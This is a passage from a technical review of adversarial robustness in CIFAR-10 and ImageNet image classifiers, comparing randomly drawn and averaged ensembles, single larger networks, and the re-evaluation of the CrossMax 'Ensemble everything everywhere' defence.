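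The attacker can fool the first ResNet-20 on 58% of the images, but fewer than one in ten of those are matching-pennies inputs (5.6% of all images). On the others, either one perturbation fools both networks or the second network withstands the attack. This is hard to reconcile with the hope that training can make ensemble members fail in mostly separate ways. Choosing a network at random does still help, because 5.6% is several times the 0.8-point difference between the two networks' risks.

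Training on ARC's perturbations instead made the pair more robust on the training images but less robust on the test images. Dbouk and Shanbhag suspect that what the second network learns from those perturbations does not generalize to new images.

### Drawing or averaging the same networks

A defender who has trained several networks can also average their scores. Dbouk and Shanbhag used the same four MRBoost networks both ways, so their ResNet-18 figures can be compared directly.

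| Four ResNet-18 networks | Unperturbed images | Under attack | Operations per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRBoost, averaged | 85.07% | 52.15% | 4.4 billion |
| MRBoost, drawn | 83.13% | 51.82% | 1.1 billion |
| BARRE, drawn | 83.54% | 52.13% | 1.1 billion |

Averaging gained almost 2 points on unperturbed images but only 0.3 points under attack. BARRE did as well under attack as the averaged MRBoost ensemble with a quarter of the computation. The two methods differed by at most 0.7 points across the three network designs and ensembles of two to four members. The fourfold saving is slightly overstated, though, because three averaged ResNet-18 networks already reached 52.15%.

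These results are disappointing for fixed rules, because at a matching-pennies input a good rule could remove the whole risk, while a draw between two members always leaves half of it. One explanation is that the fooled member is often confident enough to outweigh the others, so averaging misclassifies many of these inputs. Another is that ARC finds a larger share of the perturbations that fool the average than of those that fool the draw. The lattice climber reduced the measured accuracy of drawn MRBoost networks by about 5 points, which suggests that this second explanation is at least part of the answer. If so, the averaged ensemble's robustness advantage over the drawn one is larger than the table suggests.

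### One larger network at the same cost

An averaged ensemble runs all its members for each prediction, so a fair rival is one network that needs the same computation. Dbouk and Shanbhag argue that such networks make boosted deterministic ensembles obsolete. Their own figures for CIFAR-10 show a near tie:

| Classifier | Million operations per prediction | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Five ResNet-20, drawn (BARRE) | 81 | 47.35% |
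| One MobileNetV1 | 312 | 46.22% |
| Four ResNet-20, averaged (MRBoost) | 324 | 46.34% |
| Five MobileNetV1, drawn (BARRE) | 312 | 49.91% |
| One ResNet-18 | about 1,100 | 48.72% |
| Four MobileNetV1, averaged (MRBoost) | about 1,200 | 49.36% |

Zhang and colleagues had concluded the opposite. Their boosted ensemble of five ResNet-18 networks reached a robust accuracy of 54.42% under a 20-step gradient attack. A single ResNet-152 with slightly more parameters than the five networks together reached 52.32%, and five ResNet-18 networks trained jointly as one large model reached 51.73%. The boosted ensemble was also about 3.5 points more accurate on unperturbed images.

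Part of that lead probably comes from the loss function. MRBoost trains on a new loss that pushes the true label's score up and the wrong labels' scores down, while the larger models used the standard one. On a single ResNet-18, the new loss alone raised robust accuracy from 50.95% to 51.86%. Dbouk and Shanbhag used the new loss for all their networks, so their comparison avoids this problem, but MobileNetV1 and ResNet-20 are different designs, and one may suit the task better for a given amount of computation. The evidence is too limited to say whether boosting or a larger network works better.

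The random draw appears to have a clearer advantage. Drawing one of five ResNet-20 networks at random for each prediction beats using a single MobileNetV1 by 1.1 points, and the MobileNetV1 needs almost four times the computation per prediction. However, the defender still has to train and store all five networks, and the lead is small enough that a stronger attack could erase it.

All these ensembles are far less robust than the best single networks. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measured 67.8% accuracy under AutoAttack for two CIFAR-10 networks at the same budget, on a sample of 1,000 images. Bartoldson and colleagues had already reached 74% by scaling up adversarial training. Larger networks and longer training have so far improved robustness much more than combining small networks has. Combining such strong networks might also add a few points, but the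 results for ResNet-20 and ResNet-18 cannot establish that.

### Why RobustBench leaves out random draws

None of the drawn ensembles could enter the main public ranking. RobustBench accepts a defence only if its output generally has non-zero gradients with respect to the input, it classifies without randomness, and it does not run an optimisation for each prediction. The maintainers worry that noise can weaken attacks without adding robustness, so they exclude randomised defences unless they have concrete provable guarantees.

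An ensemble that averages scores meets all three conditions. A plain majority vote probably fails the first, because its output changes only when the input crosses a member's decision boundary, and its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere.

Lists without such rules include the kind of result the maintainers want to avoid. HyperAI's *Adversarial Robustness On Cifar 10* includes a stochastic network with 82.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, well above the 74% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached with a much larger training run. There is no way to know how much of that 82.6% reflects real robustness without testing the network against an attack adapted to its randomness.

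The rule excludes genuinely robust ensembles along with those that only seem robust because they disrupt the attack, so a defender cannot look up how a random draw from an ensemble compares with the leading single networks. RobustBench does accept results from attacks adapted to a particular defence, and it reports the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model it lists.

### The rise and fall of "Ensemble everything everywhere"

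An ensemble defence from Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), *Ensemble everything everywhere*, appeared to outperform adversarial training. It builds the ensemble inside a single ResNet-152 network. The network receives four copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise, shifts and small changes of contrast and colour. Several of its internal layers each predict a label, and these predictions form the ensemble.

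The idea came from observing that attacks on a whole network transfer poorly to its intermediate layers. When an attack makes the network mistake a dog for a car, these layers still mostly recognise a dog. If the layers do fail separately, a suitable rule for combining them should resist the attack.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also wanted to stop one overconfident member from deciding the outcome, which is the weakness of averaging described earlier. Their rule, CrossMax, works in three steps:

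1. From each member's scores, subtract that member's highest score.
2. From each label's scores, subtract the highest score that any member gives that label.
3. For each label, take the median or another fixed rank across members, and return the label with the highest result.

Suppose two members give the true label a score of 2 and a wrong label a score of 0, while a third, fooled member gives them 0 and 10. The wrong label then has the higher average score, 3.33 to 1.33. After the first step, the true label has scores of 0, 0 and −10, and the wrong label has −2, −2 and 0. The second step changes nothing because the highest score for each label is already 0. The medians are 0 for the true label and −2 for the wrong one, so CrossMax returns the true label.

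Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, without any adversarial training. With a little adversarial training, the figures rose to about 78% and 51%, which would have beaten the best published models of the time by 5 and 9 points. Attacks on the network also produced interpretable changes, such as cat-like features when the target was "cat". This made the robustness claim more believable, because attacks on robust networks often produce such changes.

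In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the network with the released code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset. Each row of the table adds to the attack in the row above, except AutoAttack, which is separate.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
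| Gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack a copy that averages scores, then transfer | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average the gradient over many random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Replacing CrossMax with an average while searching for the perturbation improved the attack more than any other change on both datasets. CrossMax had hidden the gradients needed to find adversarial perturbations, but the perturbations still existed. The layers therefore did share vulnerabilities, which earlier tests had missed because they used the wrong perturbations, ones that left the intermediate layers unharmed. The members of DVERGE ensembles had falsely appeared to have separate vulnerabilities for the same reason.

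An existing check could have exposed the weak evaluation. It rebuilds the network's last layer so that every input is guaranteed a nearby adversarial perturbation, then runs the original attack. The attack should always succeed, but it did so in only 60% of cases.

The re-evaluation also contained an error at first. Its attack ran in several stages, each measuring the budget from the previous stage's result, so the perturbations could grow to ten times the permitted size. Fort found the mistake, and the table gives the corrected results. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the perturbed images and checking them with a separate program.

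The team did not test the adversarially trained version because its code and weights were not public, so the claims of 78% and 51% have been neither confirmed nor refuted. The same is true of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's result from using CrossMax to combine ten separate ResNet-18 networks. The combination had 17 times the robust accuracy of ordinary averaging on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 6/255, but this was measured under two of AutoAttack's component attacks, both of a kind that CrossMax can mislead.

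### What a certificate can and cannot capture

A proof of robustness does not depend on the strength of the attacks used in testing. Randomised smoothing, which Zhang and colleagues count among the three established approaches to robustness, provides a proof that holds with high probability. But it may need 1,000 predictions for each image, so it takes orders of magnitude more computation than a defence that runs the network once.

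A proof that certifies a vote using its members' own certificates cannot show the protection that voting gives on matching-pennies inputs. If an attacker can fool each of three members but never two at once, a majority vote is safe, but no member can be certified, so the proof has no certificates to use. To show this protection, a proof has to treat the ensemble as a single classifier, as randomised smoothing can when the network it smooths is itself an ensemble.

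### Rankings that change with the budget

The comparisons of BARRE and MRBoost all use one perturbation budget, 8/255. Scionis and colleagues tested whether one budget is enough to rank defences. For 20 networks on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, they searched for the smallest perturbation that fools each network on each of 1,000 images. This gives robust accuracy as a function of the budget ε, so they could compare whole curves.

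The networks' ranking changed considerably with the perturbation budget. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places across the budgets tested, and under ℓ∞ all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a network trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations had a robust accuracy of 71.1%, compared with 58.9% for one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together. The second network was ahead at larger budgets and slightly better on average over the whole range.

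Under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of networks whose robust-accuracy curves cross beyond the standard budget. These two ImageNet networks had robust accuracies of 53.9% and 45.2% at 4/255, but the second was more accurate at a larger budget. Most rank changes under ℓ∞ must therefore happen at smaller budgets, where accuracy on unperturbed images matters more.

Scionis and colleagues compared single networks, but the problem should be worse for ensembles that draw one member at random. Such an ensemble beats its average member only at intermediate perturbation budgets, so its accuracy can be higher than a single network's at those budgets and lower at smaller and larger ones. An averaged ensemble can keep its advantage on unperturbed images, as the four ResNet-18 networks did, so although averaging and drawing were nearly tied at 8/255, they may not be at 2/255.

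The choice of norm can matter more than the budget. The CIFAR-10 network that ranked first under ℓ∞ was in the bottom half under each of the other three norms tested. Another network, trained against ℓ1 perturbations, was among the top three under those three norms but 16th of 20 under ℓ∞. Whether two ensemble members share a vulnerability also depends on the norm, so if an ensemble was trained and tested only under ℓ∞, drawing a member at random could help more or less under ℓ2 than it did under ℓ∞.
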